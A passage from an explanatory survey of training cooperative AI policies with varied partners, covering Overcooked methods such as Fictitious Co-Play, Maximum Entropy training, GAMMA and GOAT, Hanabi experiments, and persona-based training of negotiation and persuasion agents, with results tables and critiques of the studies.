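The baselines were self-play, training with a learned simulator of human players, and population play, in which 32 simulated cooks learn by playing with one another. Population play provides many partners but does little to keep them different. Every pair scores higher by coordinating, so the group tends to drift towards the same conventions.

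The researchers recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with different partners in random order. Participants earned 10 cents per soup, and their average bonus was $6.74, which is about 67 soups, or a little over three per game across all partners. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play policy delivered the most soup overall and did at least as well as the other teams in each kitchen. The table shows their lead over each alternative divided by the standard error of that lead. Higher values mean the difference is more certain, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

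| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Policy trained with a learned simulator | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play without checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 |

The lead over the policy trained with a learned simulator is clear for the amount of soup delivered but barely significant for people's preferences (p = 0.047). People also preferred that policy to population play, although the two delivered similar amounts of soup, so they evidently cared about more than the score.

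That learned simulator was a fairly weak comparison because the researchers had recorded only five games per kitchen, used half the data to build it, and had it imitate one blended player instead of a range of people. The experiment therefore shows that training with many invented partners works better than training with one crude imitation of a human. A better imitation, or several of them, might have worked as well, and Strouse and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

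### Why beginners make useful partners

The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see how much it mattered. Here the researchers trained a policy with the 32 finished cooks only. They also tried varying the partners' network design, with or without memory and with wide or narrow layers. Before the human study they tested all these versions with simulated partners. The human proxy in the table is a second learned simulator, built from the half of the recordings that the first one had not used. The figures are soups per game, in longer games than the human participants played:

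| Training partners | With human proxy | With held-out self-play cooks | With untrained cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished cooks only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished cooks only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three checkpoints each, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The test with the human proxy is the fairest, because the other two groups include the same kind of unskilled partners that Fictitious Co-Play trains with. Removing the checkpoints from training cut deliveries with the proxy by more than half. Varying the partners' networks recovered part of that loss, but didn't help when the checkpoints were included.

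Removing the checkpoints also shrank the population from 96 partners to 32, which could have caused the drop by itself, but another experiment rules this out. Training with just 12 partners of mixed skill, drawn from four training runs and their checkpoints, produced a policy that delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 experts. Adding more runs brought progressively smaller gains, with 10.2 soups for 16 runs, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128.

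Records of the human games suggest why an untrained network is a useful practice partner, even though it presses buttons more or less at random and people do not. People stood still most of the time, presumably while deciding what to do next. A self-play policy almost never trains with a cook who blocks the way and does nothing, whereas the Fictitious Co-Play policy had trained with many. It moved more than any other policy in four of the five kitchens. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck. The Fictitious Co-Play policy also divided its work between the two pots almost evenly, as people did, while the other policies strongly favoured one pot.

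Much like Ai and colleagues' restricted random student, the beginners provided coverage with very little realism, but this time the policy also did well with people.

### Rewarding partners for being different

In Fictitious Co-Play, the variety in partners' conventions depends on chance. If most random starts lead to cooks who walk clockwise, the policy gets little practice with cooks who walk counterclockwise. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) added a reward for partners that differ from one another in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They describe the method as domain randomization over partners' policies.

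Let $\pi^{(i)}(a \mid s)$ be the probability that partner $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Averaging over all $n$ partners gives the behaviour of the population as a whole, and the entropy of that average measures how evenly it spreads over the possible actions:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi^{(i)}(a \mid s), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,\log \bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

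While a partner trains with a copy of itself, it receives the game's reward $R$ plus a bonus for actions that are rare in the population:

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \alpha \log \bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population takes 90% of the time earns a bonus of $0.1\,\alpha$, while one it takes 5% of the time earns $3\,\alpha$. If everyone else walks clockwise, a partner can earn more reward by walking counterclockwise, as long as it doesn't lose too much of the reward for soup.

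The weakness of this measure is that a population can also score high because its members act randomly. If one cook always turns left at a junction and another always turns right, their average is half left and half right, with an entropy of 0.69. Two cooks who each toss a coin have the same average and entropy, but neither follows a convention that a policy could learn to recognise. In Counter Circuit, the two largest values of $\alpha$ that Zhao and colleagues tried gave an entropy of 1.791, while pressing all six buttons equally often gives 1.792. Five consistent partners could reach at most 1.61, so some of the measured entropy must come from randomness within individual partners.

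Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, later measured variety in a way that avoids this problem. They subtracted each partner's own randomness from the entropy of the partners' average behavior, so the score is zero if all partners behave alike. Averaged over the five kitchens, Maximum Entropy partners scored slightly higher than Fictitious Co-Play partners (0.336 against 0.309). In the Forced Coordination kitchen they scored lower (0.200 against 0.281), and two of the eight Maximum Entropy partners were nearly identical.

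Zhao and colleagues also ranked the partners by how badly the policy currently scored with them and gave it more practice with the harder ones. In the simplest version, with five partners, the hardest gets a third of the games and the easiest a fifteenth. With a human proxy, the policy did best when they used both the bonus and the weighted practice. Liu and colleagues later weighted their restaurant simulators in a similar way.

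Their policy, trained with five partners and their checkpoints, scored higher with the proxy in all five kitchens than a Fictitious Co-Play policy trained with ten. It also scored higher on average with real people recruited through Mechanical Turk, about as high as two people playing together. However, Strouse and colleagues' scores had kept rising up to 32 training runs, so using only ten put Fictitious Co-Play at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that the entropy method works better with a small population, which matters when training partners takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't show which method is better at full size.

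*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that looks for partners who play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another, because competent players who can't work together are probably following different conventions. CoMeDi's partners were clearly the most varied on Zhang and colleagues' measure, scoring 0.429.

### Larger populations in Hanabi

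Training every partner as a separate network takes a lot of memory, which keeps populations small. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, reduced memory use with ScaPT. Its partners share one large network that processes the game state, and each has a small network of its own that chooses the action. An additional training term lowers the value that the other partners assign to the action one partner has just chosen, so the partners learn to act differently. Without that term, the partners soon all chose the same actions.

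The researchers tested ScaPT in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play cards in the right order with only a few hints. Private conventions are a severe problem in Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play policies that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

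Hui and colleagues paired each finished policy with 40 policies it had not trained with, all from other researchers' self-play methods. These are the average scores in the five-player game, with all three methods using the shared network. TrajeDi is an older method that rewards partners for producing different courses of play.

| Partners in training | TrajeDi | Maximum Entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
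| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

Increasing the number of partners from two to five improved the scores of all three methods, and increasing it to eight improved them slightly more, but all three scored lower with 15. Strouse and colleagues had seen no such drop, even with 128 training runs. One possible reason is that Hui and colleagues trained every model for the same 500 rounds, so a larger population left less practice with each partner. There may also be a limit to how many different players the shared network can represent. The exact population size at which scores peak is uncertain because each method had only four training runs.

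On a server with 128 GB of memory, the ordinary versions of TrajeDi and Maximum Entropy training had room for only one partner. They scored 4.22 and 6.69 with strangers, while ScaPT scored 11.39. Most of that advantage comes from the larger population. In two-player Hanabi, where all the methods used the shared network and five partners, ScaPT and Maximum Entropy training scored almost the same, 15.95 and 15.64. Both scores are about twice self-play's 7.68. Hui and colleagues tested the methods only with programs as strangers, not with people.

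### Other explanations for good scores

A human player can make a mediocre policy look good, and a study in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how. The paper's method, COLE, keeps adding new policies to its population and concentrates practice on the partners that cooperate worst with the rest. The study recruited 148 students and kept the data of 130, more than half of whom had never played Overcooked. Each student played in all five kitchens, once with COLE and once with a policy from one of four other methods.

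In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, people scored about equally well with partners trained by COLE, Maximum Entropy training, Fictitious Co-Play and population-based training, and worse with those trained by self-play. Two cooks can do well there with little coordination, so it is a weak test of how a policy handles different partners. COLE did better than the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where good teamwork raises scores more.

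In Coordination Ring, the Maximum Entropy policy scored slightly higher than COLE and got better ratings for teamwork. Li and colleagues found from the recorded games that the Maximum Entropy policy always moved counterclockwise. People noticed this and adapted to it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more collisions. The better-rated policy thus owed its success to a fixed convention, which varied training was supposed to prevent. Zhao and colleagues had reported that their Maximum Entropy policy moved in either direction depending on where the person stood, so the same method can produce different habits in different training runs.

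An AI partner with a fixed habit can suit a patient person who plays several games, but it suits someone less well if they can't work out the habit or don't have time to. Evaluators can't use the team's score to distinguish these cases, because the score includes the effect of any adapting the person did.

The students also rated their preference between their two partners from one to seven stars, with four meaning no preference. Li and colleagues reported the averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.5 favour COLE. These were 0.88 against self-play, 0.85 against Fictitious Co-Play, 0.70 against population-based training and 0.68 against Maximum Entropy training. Fictitious Co-Play did worse against COLE than population-based training did, which would be surprising if variety among partners were all that mattered. In Strouse and colleagues' study, Fictitious Co-Play had come out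 well ahead of population play. Li and colleagues used their own version of Fictitious Co-Play, and only about 30 students made each comparison, so their finding doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that the result depends on how researchers build the population.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* examined whether a diverse population might help just because one of its members happens to play like a human. In Coordination Ring, its CoMeDi policy scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. The most useful single convention, the one that plain self-play finds, fitted about half of the situations in which the right move depends on the convention. The policy needed other conventions for the rest, which supports the case for variety.

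More varied training partners don't always produce a policy that plays better with people. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with policies from six methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training and CoMeDi. Their own policy scored highest, although its training partners were less varied in both kitchens than those of these three methods. It had also practised in many different kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the partners.

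None of these scores measures whether the partners pursue different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every self-play partner learns to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and the Fictitious Co-Play policy then spoils their soup. More training runs or checkpoints would not fix this, because all the partners learn from the same reward, which favours onion soup.

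## Game partners drawn from a learned model or chosen by an adversary

All the populations described so far are lists of partners. Strouse and colleagues used 96, and a person whose habits lie somewhere between those of two partners has no exact counterpart in training. A longer list helps, but adding conventions requires more training runs. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the list with a generative model, a network that learns from examples and produces new ones like them. Their method, GAMMA, can supply a different partner for every practice game.

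### From a list to a space

Liang and colleagues started with an existing population, paired its members with one another and recorded 100,000 games. They used these records to train a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder reads a game and compresses a cook's style into a code $z$ of 16 numbers. The decoder takes a code and the game so far, and gives a probability for each action the cook might take next. Training adjusts both halves to maximize

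$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded game, $a_t$ is the cook's action at step $t$, and $q(z \mid \tau)$ is the encoder's estimate of the code. The first term is high when the code helps the decoder predict the cook's actions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes codes that stray from a bell curve centred on zero. Without this penalty, the codes of the known cooks could end up far apart, and a code from the gap between them might produce nonsensical play. The penalty packs the codes together, so a random draw from the bell curve usually gives a cook who can play.

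The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, with a new partner code drawn for each game. It still maximizes its average score over the population, which is now a normal distribution over codes.

Many of these partners play in ways that people never do. Liang and colleagues corrected for this with a small set of recorded human games, 15 long ones for one kitchen and 38 shorter ones for another. They ran the games through the encoder, averaged the resulting codes, and moved the centre of the bell curve to that average. The curve stays just as wide, so the policy still practises with varied partners, but more of them resemble people. This should lower $C$ in the earlier bound on real failures by bringing the training weights closer to the real shares.

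They also retrained the decoder on the human games. In an early version they retrained the encoder too, and the resulting policy scored 34 points with people in the second kitchen, compared with 104 when they left the encoder unchanged. Retraining both probably caused overfitting to the few games available, and a stronger penalty $\beta$ later fixed most of the problem.

### What eighty players found

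The human study used Counter Circuit and a harder variant, Multi-strategy Counter, which has tomatoes as well as onions. A cook who misreads the partner's plan there can put the wrong ingredient in the pot and ruin the soup. Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with each kind of policy. The table compares training directly with each set of partners and training with a generative model built from the same data:

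| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generative | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum Entropy, shifted towards people | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

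The generative model significantly improved scores in six of the eight direct comparisons. The exceptions were Maximum Entropy partners in Counter Circuit, where the gain could be due to chance, and human games in Multi-strategy Counter, where the score fell, though not significantly. Thirty-eight short games may be too few to learn a full range of playing styles.

Shifting the codes towards people raised the Maximum Entropy score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in the other kitchen. Given the standard errors, the 5-point gain may be due to chance.

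The human-data row also complicates Strouse and colleagues' finding that invented partners train a better policy than an imitation of people does. In Multi-strategy Counter, a policy trained with one simple imitation of human players scored 85.3, well above the policies trained with any of the three lists of invented partners. The best method scored 93.1, which was not significantly higher. Liang and colleagues gave Fictitious Co-Play only eight training runs, a quarter of the original number, which may explain part of its poor result. Still, a few dozen recorded games are evidently enough to build an effective training partner when the game allows several plans.

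CoMeDi did badly in the tomato kitchen because none of the cooks in its population used tomatoes. It avoids including both onion cooks and tomato cooks, since together they can leave a pot that neither can use. The generative model trained on their games never used tomatoes either, which Liang and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". Sampling from a space of codes can produce partners that fall between the known ones, but not partners with a goal that none of them had.

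### Why an adversary turns to sabotage

When training draws codes at random, the policy spends much of its practice on partners it already handles well. An adversary, a second network trained to find partners with whom the policy does badly, could focus practice on those partners. This works in competitive games, where exploiting an opponent's weaknesses is part of normal play. In a cooperative game, however, the adversary can lower the score most easily by choosing partners who don't cooperate.

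Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show the problem with a small game. A simple version goes like this. Two players each choose left or right and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The partner can also refuse to play, which gives both −1. The policy being trained always chooses right. Regret is the best score anyone could have achieved with that partner minus the policy's own score:

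$$\text{Regret}(\pi, u) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', u) - J(\pi, u)$$

| Partner | Policy's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always chooses left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuses | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Refuses unless given a secret signal | −1 | 1 | 2 |

An adversary that minimizes the score picks a partner who refuses. If that partner always refuses, the policy has nothing to learn, which is the familiar weakness of the worst-user objective. An adversary that maximizes regret would not pick a partner who always refuses. Among the first three partners, it would choose the one who always goes left, because the policy can learn from that partner.

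The last row shows a problem with rewarding the adversary for regret. A partner who cooperates only after a secret signal, which researchers call a handshake, has the highest regret of all, because someone who knew the signal would do well. If the adversary can train the partner's weights, it can invent a handshake and would be rewarded for doing so.

Real training runs produce sabotage too. In Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi cooks scored 220 with their own copies and 2 with each other. The second score was low because the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish, not because their conventions were incompatible. When Lauffer and colleagues required every cook to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out pure obstruction, the cooks scored 240 both with their copies and with each other. The kitchen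 has hardly any incompatible conventions to find, and a low score between two cooks is weak evidence that they follow different conventions.

The rule still lets an adversary find real weaknesses. For a cook trained by self-play, the adversary found a partner that cut the score from 240 to 4.6 just by walking counterclockwise. The cook had learned a strategy that relied on its partners walking clockwise.

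Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, keep regret but add a reward, weighted by $\lambda$, for the score a partner achieves with its best response. They prove that the partner's score with that best response is then at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1} R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1} R_{\min}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest score any partner can reach with its best response and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest score any partner can give the current policy. If these are 240 and 0, setting $\lambda = 3$ guarantees a partner capable of 180. The guarantee doesn't stop handshakes, though, since a partner with a secret signal does very well with its best response. Wang and colleagues therefore apply both regret and the competence reward to every situation reached in training, as well as to the start of the game. A partner who becomes useless after a missed signal then loses reward from that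 point on. In Overcooked and a foraging game, the resulting policy did better with unfamiliar simulated partners than earlier methods did.

### Searching a frozen model

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, prevent the adversary from inventing anything. Their method, GOAT, takes a finished GAMMA model and freezes it. Each round then has four steps:

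1. The adversary, a small network, receives a random code and turns it into another code.
2. The frozen decoder plays a partner with that code, once with a copy of itself and once with the policy.
3. The program subtracts the second score from the first to estimate regret.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to choose codes with higher regret and the policy to reduce it.

The adversary can only choose among partners that the decoder already produces, and the decoder learned from players who were trying to make soup. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that sabotage and handshakes are impossible by design. They tested this in a one-move game with two-number codes, and the codes produced only the cooperative solutions in the training data. The claim is harder to verify in Overcooked, which is a far larger game. Lauffer and colleagues describe the approach as a limit on the adversary's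 search rather than a complete framework for preventing sabotage.

Freezing the model did not by itself keep the adversary from choosing useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimize the score instead of maximizing regret, it mostly stayed in one region of codes, where it found partners such as a cook who stood still in a corner. Two such cooks also make no soup together, so their regret is zero and the full method passes over them. When the adversary maximized regret, it concentrated on one region, then moved to another, presumably once the policy had learned to handle the first.

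The estimate of regret is flawed in a way that may matter with people, because it uses a partner's score with a copy of itself in place of the best possible score. Two cooks who only fetch onions make no soup together, but one of them is quite useful to a player who does the rest. The estimated regret for such a cook is negative, so the adversary has no reason to choose it, even though a beginner might well play that way.

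Forty people then played six rounds each, with GOAT and five earlier methods as partners in random order. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, it beat Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and training with a model that imitates people, but did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = 0.349) or plain Maximum Entropy training (p = 1.0).

Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the tie to all three methods being close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. The 2024 study makes that doubtful, because the version of GAMMA shifted towards human play scored 91 there, significantly higher than the 76 for Maximum Entropy training. GOAT's study left out that version, so it can't show whether an adversary helps more than a few recorded human games.

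The reported certainty also looks too high. For one comparison in Multi-strategy Counter, the p-value is about $10^{-180}$, which is hardly attainable when each of 40 people plays one round with each policy. The test presumably counted many measurements from the same game as independent. A 38% lead is still large enough to take seriously, but a test in two kitchens with 40 people is too small to show that the method performs better in general.

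### One partner in many kitchens

All these methods assume that a policy learns to work with new people by practising with varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) proposes varying the kitchen instead. The policy trained by ordinary self-play, but a program moved the pots, onions, plates and serving hatches for every game. The program can generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens.

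A policy trained in a single kitchen can learn a fixed routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up what is there. The routine breaks when the partner does something else. No such routine works across many kitchens, so a policy trained in many has to learn what the objects are for and how to stay out of its partner's way. Both skills carry over to new partners. The policy also needs memory, since one without memory did not reach a positive score in a simple test game.

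That game has two players and two target squares, and the players must end on different ones. A policy trained by self-play might learn to always go up, for example, and then fail with a partner who has learned the same. Policies trained by Fictitious Co-Play can adapt to either choice but fail when the squares move. Jha and colleagues' policy scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955. In Overcooked, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in each of 100 new kitchens.

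Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Jha and colleagues' policy had not trained in either kitchen, while the other methods had trained separately for each one. It still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the policy to predict the partner's moves. People gave Jha and colleagues' policy the best ratings, and it bumped into them least. Its tendency to give way may have lowered its score, since it also went along with people's poor plans.

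This comparison doesn't settle whether varying kitchens or partners matters more. The policy trained on varied kitchens was at a disadvantage because it was playing in an unfamiliar one, and the method that outscored it used a partner with some variety, though only from random noise. When Jha and colleagues combined the two sources of variety by adding E3T's noisy partner to training across kitchens, the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that so much variation at once needs larger networks and longer training.

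### Both kinds of variety

Zhang and colleagues later made the combination work. They first used Jha and colleagues' method to train partners by self-play across generated kitchens, and kept early, middle and late versions of six partners. Then they trained a new policy with these frozen partners, again in a constantly changing kitchen.

The researchers also trained the policy to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the policy can't predict it well without learning something about the partner. When they removed this task, scores with unfamiliar partners clearly dropped.

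The cleanest comparison comes from a foraging game in which both players must go to the same one of two goals. Zhang and colleagues tested each method with familiar and new partners, and with goals in familiar and new places. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed whenever the goals were in new places. Training across environments with one partner handled new places well but scored lower with new partners. When the partner and the goal locations were both new, it scored about half as much as the combined method.

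Varied environments seem to remove conventions that depend on a particular layout, such as always using the top pot, but they can't remove a convention that works in every layout, such as always going to the goal on the left. Jha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they added a second pair of target squares that was just as good as the first, their policy's score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404.

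In Overcooked, the combined method outscored every method it was compared with when playing with unfamiliar simulated partners, both in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. It also did best with imitations of human players. It scored highest in the human study described earlier, where people also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way than the other methods.

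The policy's memory contains an estimate of how skilled its partner is. A simple classifier given that memory could tell early, middle and late partners apart better than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The estimate affects what the policy does. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the policy drops its onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it fills the upper pot so at least one soup gets cooked.

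The combined method trained several partners, each for as long as Jha and colleagues trained their single policy, so it used much more computing in total. Zhang and colleagues also did not test GAMMA or GOAT, so nobody knows whether varied kitchens would beat a well-searched space of partners in a fixed kitchen.

### Varied users with a fixed task

Developers of dialogue systems often vary the simulated customer but keep the task the same. Suppose the booking agent from the first section practises with a hundred kinds of customer, all of whom want to change a flight under the same fare rules. It may learn to ask for the order number, quote the usual fee and confirm. That routine could work for all hundred but fail when a customer's ticket has different rules, much as a cook trained with Fictitious Co-Play fails when someone moves the pots.

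The earlier bound on real failures shows this gap if $u$ stands for a user and a task together. Ten kinds of user and ten equally common tasks make a hundred combinations, and training with all ten kinds of user on one task covers ten of them. The uncovered share $e$ is then 90%, and adding more kinds of user for the same task does not reduce it. The bound assumes that the policy fails on every uncovered combination, which is too pessimistic for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent has already learned something about most tasks before this training starts, whereas the game policies began with random weights.

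Varying only the tasks would leave the policy weak with new partners, as the foraging game showed. Zhang and colleagues' test can easily be adapted to dialogue by scoring the policy with both familiar and new users, on both familiar and new tasks. If the score falls mainly on new tasks, adding more personas is unlikely to help.

These populations also keep the number of people fixed. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) had 30 participants play a three-cook version of Overcooked in teams of two people and one AI. The AI has to adapt as the two people work out how to coordinate with each other, and the possible combinations grow too fast for a population to cover. Sheng and Paleja kept a varied population but added a reward for steering the team towards patterns of play that had scored well in training. Their policy did better than methods that relied on partner variety alone.

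## Negotiation and persuasion against forty personas

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, a buyer and a seller have conflicting goals, so a simulated user in a negotiation has to resist the policy. General language models do this badly because they tend to please whoever they are talking to. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) instructed forty simulated users with different personalities to resist, and trained an agent called TRIP against all of them. This was an early use of a persona population to train a language-model agent. The paper's comparisons of training methods are still useful, although later persuasion researchers also train the simulated users alongside the policy. Its success rates are weak evidence of what agents can do now, because GPT-3.5 played the users.

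### Haggling and asking for donations

In the price task, the agent is the buyer and the simulated user is the seller of something advertised on Craigslist, a site for classified ads. For one road bike, the seller hopes for $285 and the buyer for $142. They have ten rounds to agree, and a separate copy of GPT-3.5 judges whether they have done so. The researchers count deals, and also measure how far the price moved towards the buyer's target:

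$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{P_{\text{deal}} - P_{\text{seller}}}{P_{\text{buyer}} - P_{\text{seller}}}$$

A price of $200 for the bike gives $(200-285)/(142-285) = 0.59$. No deal counts as 0.

The donation task comes from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which collected 1,017 conversations between pairs of Mechanical Turk workers. One worker in each pair was asked to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The other knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Of the workers being persuaded, 54% donated. The paper lists ten strategies that the persuaders used, such as appealing to emotion, citing the charity's record, telling a personal story or asking for a small gift first.

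In TRIP's version, the agent does the persuading. The simulated user is told that it knows little about the charity and has little wish to donate at the start. After every turn, the program asks the simulated user whether it would be interested in donating, and a yes counts as success. This definition is generous, since about four in ten of Wang and colleagues' participants who agreed to donate during the chat then gave nothing.

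### A user made from a trait, a style and seven tactics

For each persona, GPT-4 picks one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one of four decision-making styles (directive, analytical, conceptual and behavioral). This gives 20 combinations. GPT-4 then turns each combination into short descriptions of invented people, such as a 28-year-old software developer who is curious and considers all the information before choosing.

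The third ingredient is a list of tactics from research on how people resist persuasion. A simulated user can question the charity's honesty, argue that giving is someone else's responsibility, ask for more information, say it is short of money, put off the decision, cite a personal preference or flatly refuse. GPT-3.5 receives the description, the tactics and the conversation so far, and writes one short sentence in character.

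Zhang and colleagues used 40 of these users for training and 300 for testing on each task, which is about two training users and fifteen test users per combination. The scheme is cruder than a personality questionnaire, which scores everyone from low to high on all five traits. Each persona here has only one trait, always at a high level, so none is defined by a low score, such as being disagreeable or introverted.

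### The training loop

TRIP trains only its planner, a small language model that chooses a strategy for the next message. A larger model then writes the message. This design comes from *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose agent, PPDPP, was trained with a single role-played user.

TRIP's planner first learns to copy the strategies people chose in recorded conversations. It then holds 1,000 practice conversations, about 25 with each simulated user:

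1. The program draws one of the forty users.
2. Before each of the agent's turns, GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and writes down what the user is probably aiming for, such as a target price, and what they are likely to do next.
3. The planner reads this guess and the conversation, and picks one of 11 bargaining moves or one of the ten persuasion strategies.
4. The larger model turns the choice into a message, and the simulated user replies.
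5. Every turn costs 0.1. At the end, failure brings −1.0, a donation brings 1.0, and a deal brings the buyer's share of the price gap.
6. An algorithm called REINFORCE updates the planner's weights.

For each choice $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, REINFORCE changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$ onwards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A negative total makes the choice less likely in similar situations. A donation on the fourth turn earns about 0.7 in total, and a failure after ten turns about −1.9. In the price task, paying everything the seller asks earns 0 at the end, which is still a full point better than walking away.

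### Uneven results across personas

Before training TRIP, Zhang and colleagues tested PPDPP on the 300 users. The table shows PPDPP's success rates in per cent. The last column gives its lead in donations over a language model with no planner, in percentage points.

| Persona | Deals | Donations | Lead in donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 76 | 47 | +34 |
| Conscientiousness | 69 | 39 | +33 |
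| Extraversion | 74 | 45 | +35 |
| Agreeableness | 40 | 18 | +12 |
| Neuroticism | 31 | 12 | +2 |
| Analytical | 37 | 16 | +9 |
| Directive | 41 | 12 | −2 |
| Behavioral | 78 | 53 | +37 |
| Conceptual | 77 | 49 | +36 |

The lead averaged 23 points, but training on one user helped a great deal with some personas and hardly at all with others.

TRIP won donations from 55% of the test users, compared with 32% for PPDPP and 9% for the model without a planner. It closed deals with 69% of sellers (against 59% and 44%), and its average share of the price gap was 0.41 (against 0.31 and 0.22). It also did better than the other agents with every persona, including the neurotic and directive ones.

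### Separating the population from the guessing

TRIP differs from PPDPP in two ways, since it trains with many users and also guesses what each user is up to. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with only one of these changes, and versions with ten users instead of forty. PPDPP fills the place of the version with neither. All figures are success rates in per cent:

| Users in training | Deals, no guessing | Deals, guessing | Donations, no guessing | Donations, guessing |
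|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 47.3 |
| 40 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 51.3 | 55.3 |

Most of TRIP's advantage came from training with a population of users. Without guessing, training with forty users instead of one raised donations by 19 points and deals by 11. With only one user in training, guessing raised donations by 12 points and did not improve deals. With forty, guessing raised donations by only 4 points and lowered deals by 1. The 4-point gain is about one standard error with 300 test users, so it could easily be chance.

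But the single training user had no persona, so moving from one user to forty gave the planner both more users and users like those in the test. Training a planner on one stubborn persona would have shown how much of the 19 points came from variety, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

The step from ten users to forty is a cleaner comparison because both groups come from the same scheme. It raised donations by 4 points without guessing and 8 with it, and deals by 6 points without guessing and 2 with it. Ten users can cover at most half of the 20 combinations, so these smaller gains are roughly the benefit of covering the rest.

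Variety also slowed early training. Over the first 400 practice conversations, the planners trained with ten and forty users improved more slowly than PPDPP. The one with forty users overtook PPDPP after about 500. PPDPP's bargaining got worse after about 600, which suggests that it was adapting to the quirks of its one user.

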